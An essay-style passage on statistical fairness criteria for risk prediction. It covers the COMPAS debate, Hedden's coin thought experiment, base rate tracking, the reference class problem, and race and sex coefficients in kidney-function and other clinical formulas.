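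Eidelson doubts that this is a distinct wrong. He changes the example so that the state gives prisoners a personality test that measures their tendency to violence. One prisoner does badly because of childhood abuse, and others do equally badly for different reasons. The state has no interest in the abuse, and Eidelson sees no reason for it to treat that prisoner differently from others who pose the same risk, are equally badly off and bear equal responsibility for their situation. He thinks much of the discomfort in Hellman's original case comes from the state seeming to accept the abuse by using it as a data point. Hellman has replied that she still thinks the effects of a wrong can matter in this way, and that their intuitions may differ.

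The disagreement affects COMPAS because it uses criminal history. Criminal history would predict new crimes even in a just society, so on Eidelson's view using it does not exploit an injustice. On Hellman's view, using it could still wrong a defendant whose record resulted from an injustice.

Eidelson's own objection to such predictions is to their consequences. When prison and unemployment fall heavily on one race, people come to associate that race with crime, employers avoid its members, and their children grow up with fewer opportunities. Decisions based on accurate predictions help to keep this pattern going, whatever caused it. This gives a court some reason to discount even a correct base rate, but only if doing so reduces the inequality. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules and leaves disadvantaged borrowers bankrupt. Similarly, releasing more high-risk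 defendants might help a poor neighbourhood by keeping families together, or harm it if the victims of new crimes live there too.

### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

American courts and parole boards still use risk scores, and researchers still use the Broward County data. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, reports that many courts use COMPAS for bail and sentencing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at around 65%, about the same as guesses by people with no expertise in criminal justice. Some researchers now use newer records. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses a dataset assembled in 2021 by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. It proposes tests for whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce.

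Others now doubt that choosing between fairness criteria was ever the main issue. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, judges in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that the movement for fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He thinks differences in error rates are a useful warning that a system may be discriminatory, but that builders shouldn't force them to zero. He also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants could hardly understand or challenge.

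Sabera goes further and rejects any use of predictions in punishment and policing. On this view, treating defendants as individuals means punishing them only for what they have done and recognising that they can still choose to act differently. No adjustment to the scores can achieve this. The argument applies most clearly to sentencing, since detention before trial is not meant as punishment. Sabera would allow such detention in rare cases where a person's own actions, rather than a group's statistics, point to a grave threat. Algorithms could still use base rates to help governments find the causes of crime and decide where to spend money on schools or poverty relief, but not to determine how a court treats a particular person.

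## A coin-flipping thought experiment and the choice of fairness criterion

When two groups have different base rates, no imperfect risk tool can be calibrated within both groups and also give them equal error rates. A court that wants a fair tool therefore has to know which of these properties, if either, fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines a case in which the predictions are plainly fair and checks which criteria they meet.

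### Two rooms of coins

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads for everyone above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room each person is in.

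Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 0.75 coins and 1 of the 0.125 coins land heads. In room B, 6 of the 0.6 coins and 4 of the 0.4 coins land heads. Each room has 20 people and 10 heads, so the base rates are equal.

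| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision (share of "heads" predictions that are right) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

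Hedden tests eleven proposed fairness criteria. Ten fail here, including equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision. Unequal base rates cannot explain these failures, because both rooms have the same base rate. Only calibration within groups holds, because in each room 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and likewise for the other scores. Since the predictions are fair to everyone in both rooms, Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten criteria that fail.

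The error rates differ because more of the coins in room B have a chance of heads near 0.5. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads will often land tails, and nobody can predict when. Similarly, a court could treat defendants with equal risk alike and still make more mistakes in a group where many people are near the cut-off.

Calibration is the only criterion the example does not rule out, but that does not prove that fairness requires it. Hedden argues for calibration on the ground that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups, which looks like treating them differently because of their group.

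Hedden also considers coins without labels. Suppose people know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Then the only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B, so the predictor has to use the room. Some people think fairness forbids using group membership at all. Hedden is inclined to give up that rule rather than calibration.

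The room matters in this version because no better information is available. In the original version, the label screens off the room, which means that once someone knows the label, learning the room no longer changes the probability. Information about people usually falls between these two cases. A court can learn a good deal about a defendant's risk from his criminal record, but rarely so much that every group statistic becomes irrelevant.

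### People are not coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept Hedden's reasoning but doubt that it applies to machine learning. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant, so a model has to estimate his risk from what other people did. They argue that equal error rates might still be a requirement for such predictions, even if they are not for coins.

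People differ from coins partly in degree. The car insurer's forecast combined a driver's own ten-year record with the average for other drivers, and a longer record would have counted for more. Hedden also gives a version of his example that allows predictions from other people's data. If we take any calibrated model of real people, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and sort the borrowers into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the model has not treated anyone unfairly because of their room.

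However, random sorting seldom produces a large gap between large groups. In Broward County, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by 22 percentage points. Each rate came from more than a thousand people, so the gap almost certainly has a systematic cause, such as a difference in risk, in the records or in policing. Hedden's example shows that a gap in error rates need not be unfair, but he agrees that it can be evidence of unfairness.

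### Two defences of error rates

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) treats error rates as evidence of this sort. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She favours comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS in Broward County, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool's mistakes leaned towards detention for Black defendants and towards release for white defendants. Hellman thinks that unequal ratios are not unfair in themselves, but that they give a court reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

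Hedden's rooms are no objection to this view. Their ratios differ (3 and 1), but an investigator would find nothing wrong. Hellman's separation of belief from action is harder to defend, because judges act on what they believe, and a judge who does not know what a score implies about a defendant cannot decide well whether to detain him.

Hellman's main remedy is to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by using race to set the weight it gives other facts. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A model that didn't use race would give housing the same weight for everyone and overstate the risk of Black defendants who had moved often. Using race in this way improves how the model interprets evidence about individuals, without raising or lowering the scores of everyone in a group. She argues that American law is less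 of an obstacle to this than many people assume.

Another defence of equalized odds changes what counts as an error. If a judge may detain anyone whose risk is above 50%, a prediction is an error only if it puts the defendant on the wrong side of that threshold. A man with a 60% risk belongs above it even if he never commits another crime. By this standard, the coin predictor makes no errors in either room, because it puts everyone on the correct side. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, and Hedden's example no longer counts against that criterion. However, nobody can calculate these error rates from court records, which show what defendants did but not how likely they were to do it.

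### Base rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking as a requirement of fairness in its own right. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, which ties scores to the facts about groups more directly than calibration does.

A fully calibrated score always passes this test. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove this in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, and explain that a score can meet a weaker form of calibration without tracking base rates. Weak calibration requires people with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score.

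For example, suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 0.2 or 0.8. In both groups, 40% of the people with the lower score have the outcome, as do 60% of those with the higher one. The tool is weakly calibrated, although its scores are too extreme. Suppose also that 75 of the 100 people in group A have the higher score, compared with 25 of the 100 in group B. The average scores are then 0.65 and 0.35, a difference of 30 percentage points, while the base rates are 55% and 45%, a difference of only 10.

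Whether this harms anyone depends on how people use the scores. A lender that read them as probabilities and set interest rates accordingly would overcharge group A, but one that knew the true rates behind the two scores could correct for the exaggeration. *Reevaluating COMPAS* notes that COMPAS satisfies weak calibration. It could therefore still violate base rate tracking. To test this, an analyst has to convert COMPAS's ranks to probabilities and compare them with base rates, and the result may depend on the conversion.

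Base rate tracking does not escape the conflict with equal error rates. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who will have the outcome, and y the average score of those who will not. Then

average score − base rate = y − p × (1 − x + y)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in both groups. If x and y are also the same in both, the right side can match only if the base rates are equal or 1 − x + y is zero, which means every prediction is perfect. Stewart and colleagues show that the conflict remains if the criterion compares ratios instead of differences.

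### Similar groups and similar people

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, connects his criterion to the principle that similar people should be treated alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave this principle a mathematical form in 2012, called the Lipschitz condition:

difference between two people's scores ≤ difference between the two people

If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 on some agreed scale, their scores may differ by at most 0.1. Base rate tracking sets the same kind of limit for groups, whose average scores may differ by no more than their base rates do. It also requires that the average scores differ by no less, which Eva thinks is just as important. If women reoffended much less often than men, it would be unfair to women to predict similar rates for both.

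The Lipschitz condition is hard to apply because it needs an agreed scale of similarity between people. A lender could train a second model to identify which facts about applicants predict default, but someone would then have to check whether that model was fair. Several models might also predict default equally well from different facts, and so class different applicants as alike. Asking people to judge similarity would bring in their prejudices. Eva argues that comparing groups avoids these problems because their base rates provide a natural scale. On that scale, two groups are similar with respect to default if similar shares of their members default.

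This solution works by ignoring differences between individuals. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva accepts that base rate tracking cannot detect such a swap and would combine it with other criteria, such as calibration, which the lender would violate by swapping many scores. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, which can take as much moral judgement as deciding which facts make two people alike.

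Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, discusses an example from Eva's earlier paper that shows the consequences. An insurer scores drivers by their credit history alone:

| Drivers | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers each have an average accident rate of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the scores satisfy base rate tracking. They are not calibrated by age, because a score of 5% corresponds to an accident rate of 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old drivers. Eva considers the scores fair to both age groups, since the errors cancel out. Hu disagrees, because credit history does not predict risk among young drivers. A young driver with bad credit gets twice the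 score of an equally safe young driver with good credit, and it does not help him that his age group does as well as the other on average.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group whose statistic someone uses to assign a probability to one of its members. Most people belong to many possible reference classes, often with different rates. The taxi problem gave only one, the cabs in the city, of which 15% were Blue. But the accident happened at night, and if 40% of the cabs working at night were Blue, the probability that the cab was Blue, given the same witness report, would be 73% instead of 41%. Using the cabs in that district, or those on the road at that hour, might give other answers.

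The nineteenth-century logician John Venn raised the problem, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises in some form under every major interpretation of probability.

Hu uses it against a common defence of calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people from different groups. She imagines a tool that gives many people a risk score of 8. The table shows what share of them have the outcome in each of eight equally sized groups.

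| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so people with a score of 8 have the same rate whether they are Black or white, at both ages, and for each combination of race and age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk appears to be 80% if a judge considers only her race or only her age, 67.5% if he considers only her sex, and 70% if he considers all three. He cannot use calibration by race to decide which figure to use.

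Requiring calibration within every possible group would not help, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. Suppose some people with a score of 0.8 will have the outcome and others will not. Those who will have it form a group whose true rate is 100%, so the score is wrong for that group. Hu adds that if someone found a general method for choosing the right reference class, a judge could look up the rate for Emily's class directly and would not need calibration to interpret her score.

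### What the objection damages

Hu's table refutes the claim that calibration by race fixes what an individual's score means. But the score does screen off race for a judge who knows nothing else about the person. If someone has an 8, learning their race leaves the probability at 80%. Once the judge also knows the person's sex, race can change the probability. Among women with an 8, the rate is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. Calibration therefore describes what race adds to a particular set of information, which can change when the judge learns something else.

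Calibration is still a useful test. Comparing men and women who score 8 shows that the tool overstates women's risk and understates men's, and a judge who knows this can make better decisions. Hu's argument is compatible with this use, because she disputes the claim about meaning and allows that calibration may matter to fairness for other reasons. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not others, depending on how the scores affect people's interests.

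The reference class problem arises when a model builder treats a group's stated rate as the probability for one of its members. Matching a hospital's average forecast to the known complication rate for the same patients avoids the problem because it does not assume that any patient is typical. Hu thinks Eva's criterion has the same problem if it is meant to protect individuals. Two loan applicants of different races do not have the same risk of default merely because their racial groups have the same base rate.

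Suppose a published table shows that 80% of white people with an 8 have the outcome, and a builder replaces her 70% estimate for Emily with that figure. She would be discarding what she knew about Emily's sex and age. The 80% is an average of four rates, one of which is the 70%. A figure for a broad group should not override a reliable figure for a narrower group within the same population. The broader figure can still improve the estimate if the narrower one comes from very few records or from a different population.

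### Narrower groups and more groups

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Emily, that would be white women aged 20 with a score of 8, if the records include enough of them. The standard error of the 70% figure (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 1.4 percentage points if it came from 1,000 women, but about 14 points if it came from 10, which is more than the difference between any two of the three figures suggested for Emily. Adding more facts about Emily eventually narrows the class to her alone.

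Reichenbach's rule may also fail to identify a single class. Suppose there are too few records for white women aged 20, but plenty for slightly broader groups. The rate is 80% for white 20-year-olds, 65% for white women and 65% for 20-year-old women. Each class uses two facts about Emily, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The actuaries' credibility weight is a compromise between a narrow class and a broad one, but the builder still has to choose the broad class. If she gives a weight of one half to the 70% for Emily's own group, combining it with the rate for all women gives 69%, and combining it with the rate for all white people gives 75%. The builder could sensibly choose by testing which combination predicts better on past cases, though this shows only which method works best on average. Hájek thinks the prospects are "dim" for any theory that would identify the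 right reference class in general.

Computer scientists have developed a different remedy called multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, including combinations such as young white women. One way to achieve it is to find a group whose scores are wrong on average, correct those scores, and repeat.

In Hu's example, the builder might start by reading an 8 as 80%. She finds that this is too high for women and too low for men, so she changes the score to 67.5% for women and 92.5% for men. The scores are now calibrated by sex but no longer by race. Among people with the new score of 67.5%, the rate is 70% for Black people and 65% for white people. She has to correct these scores too, and continue until the scores are calibrated for every group on her list. If the list includes all eight groups in the table, Emily's score ends up at 70%.

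Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate but notes that an imperfect model will always remain miscalibrated for some groups. This is less worrying when nobody could identify the group in advance, as with the people the model will turn out to have misjudged, because a builder can use a group to improve a prediction only if she knows who belongs to it when she makes the prediction. It is more serious for recognisable groups that she left off the list, such as people with a particular disability, and for groups with too few records to check. Multicalibration also does not specify which groups should be on the list.

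### The same standard for employers

The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that fairness requires calibration, but his reason is that nobody demands it of human decision-makers. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges every applicant without regard to sex and is right about 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

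| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of "qualified" verdicts that are right | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are 10% for both sexes, but a verdict of "qualified" is much more reliable for men. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. This committee would pass that test, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that it was unbiased. If fairness required calibration, the men could complain of bias against them, even if the committee gave every man a few extra points for being male, which seems absurd to Lippert-Rasmussen.

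He then asks why a court's algorithm should have to meet a requirement that the committee does not. The use of a computer cannot be the reason, since a program that reached the same verdict as the committee on every applicant would be no less fair. He also does not think it matters that courts punish people while employers offer benefits, or that courts are part of the state. He concludes that the same standard should apply to both, and that this standard does not require calibration.

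The comparison is persuasive, but it supports equal error rates less strongly than it might seem to. The test with identical applications checks whether changing an applicant's sex would change the verdict. COMPAS would probably pass a similar test for race, because race is not one of its inputs, even though its error rates differ between racial groups. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) is confident that algorithms and employers should face the same standard but less sure what that standard is. He allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

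His example also shows how following a stated statistic could do harm. Suppose someone tells the committee that 36% of male applicants are qualified and only 4% of female applicants. A woman the committee judges qualified then has a 27% chance of actually being qualified, so if it wants only people who are more likely than not to be qualified, it should reject every woman. This would reduce its mistakes from 100 to 70, but all 20 qualified women would lose their chance of the job because so few other women had been able to gain experience.

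The committee could instead collect more individual evidence. If it gave everyone it judged qualified a second, equally accurate, independent assessment, a woman who passed both would have a 77% chance of being qualified, and a man 98%. The base rates would still affect these probabilities, but they would no longer rule out every woman.

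## Race coefficients in kidney and other medical formulas

Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee could rely less on group averages by assessing each applicant a second time. Similarly, doctors estimating kidney function can use a second blood test to learn how a patient differs from the average. But for about two decades, American laboratories commonly used only one test and multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black.

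### Estimating kidney function from creatinine

The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors express it in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, gives an average of 116 for people in their twenties and 75 for those over 70. Measuring GFR directly takes too long for routine care, because a clinic has to inject a substance and track how quickly the body clears it.

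Laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. Failing kidneys remove less of it, so its level rises. But muscular people produce more creatinine, so someone with healthy kidneys can have the same level as someone with diseased kidneys. The equations use age and sex to allow for typical differences in muscle.

Race entered the calculation in 1999 with *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), which fitted an equation to 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than other patients with the same measured GFR. A later version, which NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* reproduces, multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.212. A new equation in 2009 reduced the multiplier to 1.159. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams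 per decilitre, the 2009 equation is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age (× 1.159 if Black)

For a 49-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the formula estimates a GFR of 18.0 if he is not Black and 20.9 if he is. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20, or when they start dialysis. The non-Black man therefore qualifies and the Black man does not, although their test results are identical. The Black man would qualify only when his estimate without the multiplier fell to 17.3. If it fell by 1.5 a year, he would qualify almost two years after a non-Black man with the same results.

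### Where the 1.159 came from

Researchers computed the 1.159 ratio from their data, in which Black participants' measured GFR averaged about 16% higher than that of other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. When laboratories put that number into their software, it became a stated statistic for every later patient, and no patient's own results could change it.

The sample pooled 8,254 people from ten studies, 2,601 of them Black, but it was not representative. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Black participants differed from the others in many ways. Their average measured GFR was 56, compared with 73 for the others. Among Black participants, 11% had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others, and 3% were potential kidney donors, compared with 17%. Part of the 16% may therefore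 reflect which kinds of patients each study recruited.

The usual explanation for the gap was that Black people have more muscle. Franks, in *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations?*, traces this claim to three studies cited in 1999. Together they included only 176 Black children and adults and were only loosely related to muscle mass. The 1999 sample had just 197 Black patients. Later researchers found that the link between race and creatinine remained after they adjusted for height, weight and body composition. This finding counts against the muscle explanation, but it also suggests that the gap did not simply result from that mistaken belief.

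### Objections to the multiplier

Race is a crude proxy for whatever causes the gap. Franks gives the example of Barack Obama, who has a Black father and a white mother. His doctor would have had to multiply his estimate by either 1.159 or 1. Some doctors also guess a patient's race from appearance.

Differences between individuals are also much larger than the average difference between the groups. When Inker and colleagues tested the creatinine equations, 10% to 15% of the estimates were more than 30% away from the measured GFR. A 30% error is about twice the race adjustment, and doctors cannot use the multiplier to identify patients whose estimates are that far off.

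A second blood test measures cystatin C, a protein that nearly all the body's cells produce at a fairly steady rate, so its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. When researchers combined the two in a 2012 equation, the multiplier for Black patients fell from 1.159 to 1.08, so knowing a patient's race changed the estimate by only about half as much. The equation that uses cystatin C alone has never included race, and it is about as accurate as the creatinine equation that does.

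*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of the equations that use both markers and found the same average error, 1.8, for Black and non-Black participants. The result for Black participants was much less certain, with a 95% interval about three times as wide. Measuring GFR directly would make race irrelevant to the estimate.

### The race-free equation of 2021

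Some hospitals dropped the multiplier and gave Black patients the estimate anyone else would have received. Inker and colleagues instead refitted the creatinine equation without race, using the 2009 data. They compared the versions on 4,050 people from 12 studies, including 579 Black participants. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated GFR.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
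|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Both race-free versions leave a gap of about 7.6 between the groups' errors. The 2021 equation splits the error between the groups, while dropping the multiplier puts nearly all of it on Black patients. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, which changed the size of each group's error but not the gap. An equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex gives the same estimate for any two people who match on all three, so it cannot remove an average difference between groups.

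For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9, the 2021 equation, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives in full, is:

estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The 49-year-old man now gets an estimate of 19.2 whatever his race. If he is Black, he can join the waiting list sooner. But a white man of the same age whose old estimate was 19 now gets 20.3, so he has to wait longer to join.

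Critics were right that the multiplier of 1.159 was too high, at least in this sample, where it made estimates less accurate for Black participants than for others. But leaving it out caused a larger error in the opposite direction. By a rough calculation, a multiplier of about 1.1 would have fitted these participants better than either 1.159 or no multiplier. The sample is weak evidence about patients who need a transplant, because only 14 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

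Chi-yuan Hsu, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, said in Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* that he "personally wanted race out of the equation". He also thought removing it would do harm as well as good, because the multiplier made estimates for Black patients more accurate.

Doctors reduce the dose of many drugs, or avoid them, when a patient's kidneys clear them slowly, so one danger of a wrong GFR estimate is a wrong prescription. Suppose a drug is unsafe below a GFR of 30. If a Black patient's true GFR is 31, an estimate only 5% too low would lead his doctor to withhold the drug. If a white patient's true GFR is 29, an estimate 5% too high could lead to a harmful prescription. Inker and colleagues warn of both risks.

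An underestimate can therefore help a patient who needs a transplant and harm the same patient when he needs a drug. No single multiplier suits both decisions, so there is good reason to order a cystatin C test when an estimate is close to a threshold. In Inker and colleagues' tests, the race-free equation that combined cystatin C with creatinine was more accurate than the one using creatinine alone, and its errors differed less between the groups. Over 90% of its estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured GFR.

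Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020 that considered 26 approaches. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it judged them on six criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for care and how easily laboratories could adopt them. In September 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the new creatinine equation immediately and use cystatin C more often to confirm the result.

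### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time that Black patients had already lost because of the old equations, so from January 2023 OPTN also required hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times, as its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. Hospitals had a year to review their lists.

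To correct a waiting time, a hospital has to find an old test result that gave an estimate above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. OPTN could have given every Black candidate the same credit, but this would have replaced one group average with another, giving some patients more time than they had lost and others less.

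HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports an evaluation by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a correction to their wait time. The corrections totaled 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per person. The median was lower, at 1.7 years, because some very long delays raised the average.

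When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.1 a month, as it did for everyone else. Among other candidates, the initial change was 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the people with a correction received a kidney during the study. Many of them would eventually have received one without the correction, so the rise in the rate better measures the policy's effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

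Other candidates may still have lost out, despite the finding about them. The policy changes places in a queue, so when one patient moves up, others move down. The total number of transplants was rising during the study, which may have hidden their losses.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons at a large Chicago hospital. Of 274 patients who might have qualified, 109 gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time. The hospital could not find a suitable test result for another 104, and the remaining 61 had already left the list, received a transplant or died.

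Some missing test results were probably in other clinics' files, but some tests were never done. A patient who first learns of his kidney disease when he needs emergency dialysis has no earlier results to submit. Requiring individual evidence makes each correction more accurate but leaves out people who had little medical care. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals employ staff to help patients find old records.

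### Why the sex coefficient stayed

The 2021 equation still adjusts for sex, and that adjustment is larger than the old one for race. At creatinine levels above 0.9, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than that of a man with the same age and test result. The man with an estimate of 19.2 would get 14.4 if he were a woman.

The official reason for dropping race was that it is a social category and does not reliably reflect genetic differences. Sex is more directly connected to creatinine, because men have much more muscle on average. Removing sex would also cause larger errors, since a single formula would have to compromise between groups whose estimates differ by about 25%, compared with about 16% for race. A formula without sex would overestimate women's kidney function and delay their treatment.

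But some objections to the race multiplier apply to sex too. The estimate may be too low for a woman with a lot of muscle and too high for a man with very little. Current equations use the sex recorded at birth, which may poorly reflect muscle mass in someone who has taken hormones for years. A cystatin C test reduces this problem as well, because the equation based on it lowers a woman's estimate by only about 7%.

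A general rule against group averages cannot explain why kidney formulas kept sex but dropped race. The better argument is that sex is more predictive than race, for a reason doctors understand, and that using sex does not delay care for a group that already has worse access to care. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, and they are less likely to receive a transplant.

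### Race norms in the NFL settlement

A settlement between the National Football League and its former players paid compensation for loss of mental ability. To decide whether a player was impaired, an examiner compared his test scores with norms, the scores expected of healthy people like him. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* explains that race-based norms set a stricter threshold for impairment for Black people.

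Suppose a player counts as impaired if he scores at least 15 points below the norm on a test. If the norm is 50 for white players and 45 for Black players, the thresholds are 35 and 30. A white player who scores 33 qualifies for compensation, but a Black player with the same score does not. If both men would have scored 50 before their careers, both have lost 17 points.

Psychologists used such norms to avoid misdiagnosing healthy Black players. If these players scored 45 on average, a common threshold of 35 would wrongly classify about 16% of them as impaired, compared with 7% of healthy white players. A false diagnosis of dementia can be very harmful. But the norms used race as a substitute for social and economic conditions that affect test scores, such as the quality of schooling. An examiner could ask about these conditions directly or look for a player's earlier test results.

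The settlement was meant to compensate each player for his own loss, but a group average cannot establish his original ability. If poor schools caused the lower average, using the norm also made an earlier disadvantage a reason to refuse payment, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. The league has since stopped using race-based norms for these decisions.

### A race adjustment that sent more Black patients for screening

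In kidney care and the NFL settlement, adjusting for race made it harder for Black people to get help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a case in which it made getting help easier. The researchers predicted which of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Of these adults, 69% were Black and the rest were white.

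Family history is an important risk factor, but the accuracy of a patient's record depends on what the patient knows and what the doctor asks. In this study, 7.2% of Black participants did not know whether they had a family history of cancer, compared with 4.4% of white participants. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a relative with colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often.

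Zink and colleagues built two models that used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The second model also included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ by race.

| | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for a reported family history, white participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for a reported family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
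| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for white participants and hardly at all for Black participants. The race-blind model had to use one figure for both, so it gave family history too much weight for Black participants and too little for white participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall and overestimated white participants' risk. The race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups. Adjusting for race barely improved the ranking of people within each group, so its main effect was to raise Black participants' predicted risk relative to white participants'.

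The researchers consider unequal recording an important reason for these results, but missing histories alone can explain very little. If Black participants had as many affected relatives as white participants, about 2.5% of Black participants would have an unreported family history. Adding those people to the group with no reported history would reduce the odds ratio only from 1.80 to about 1.76. Mistaken reports, such as naming the wrong type of cancer, and differences in screening could each weaken the link much more. Family history still predicted cancer better for white participants when Zink and colleagues tried other ways of coding it and added controls for income, education and insurance.

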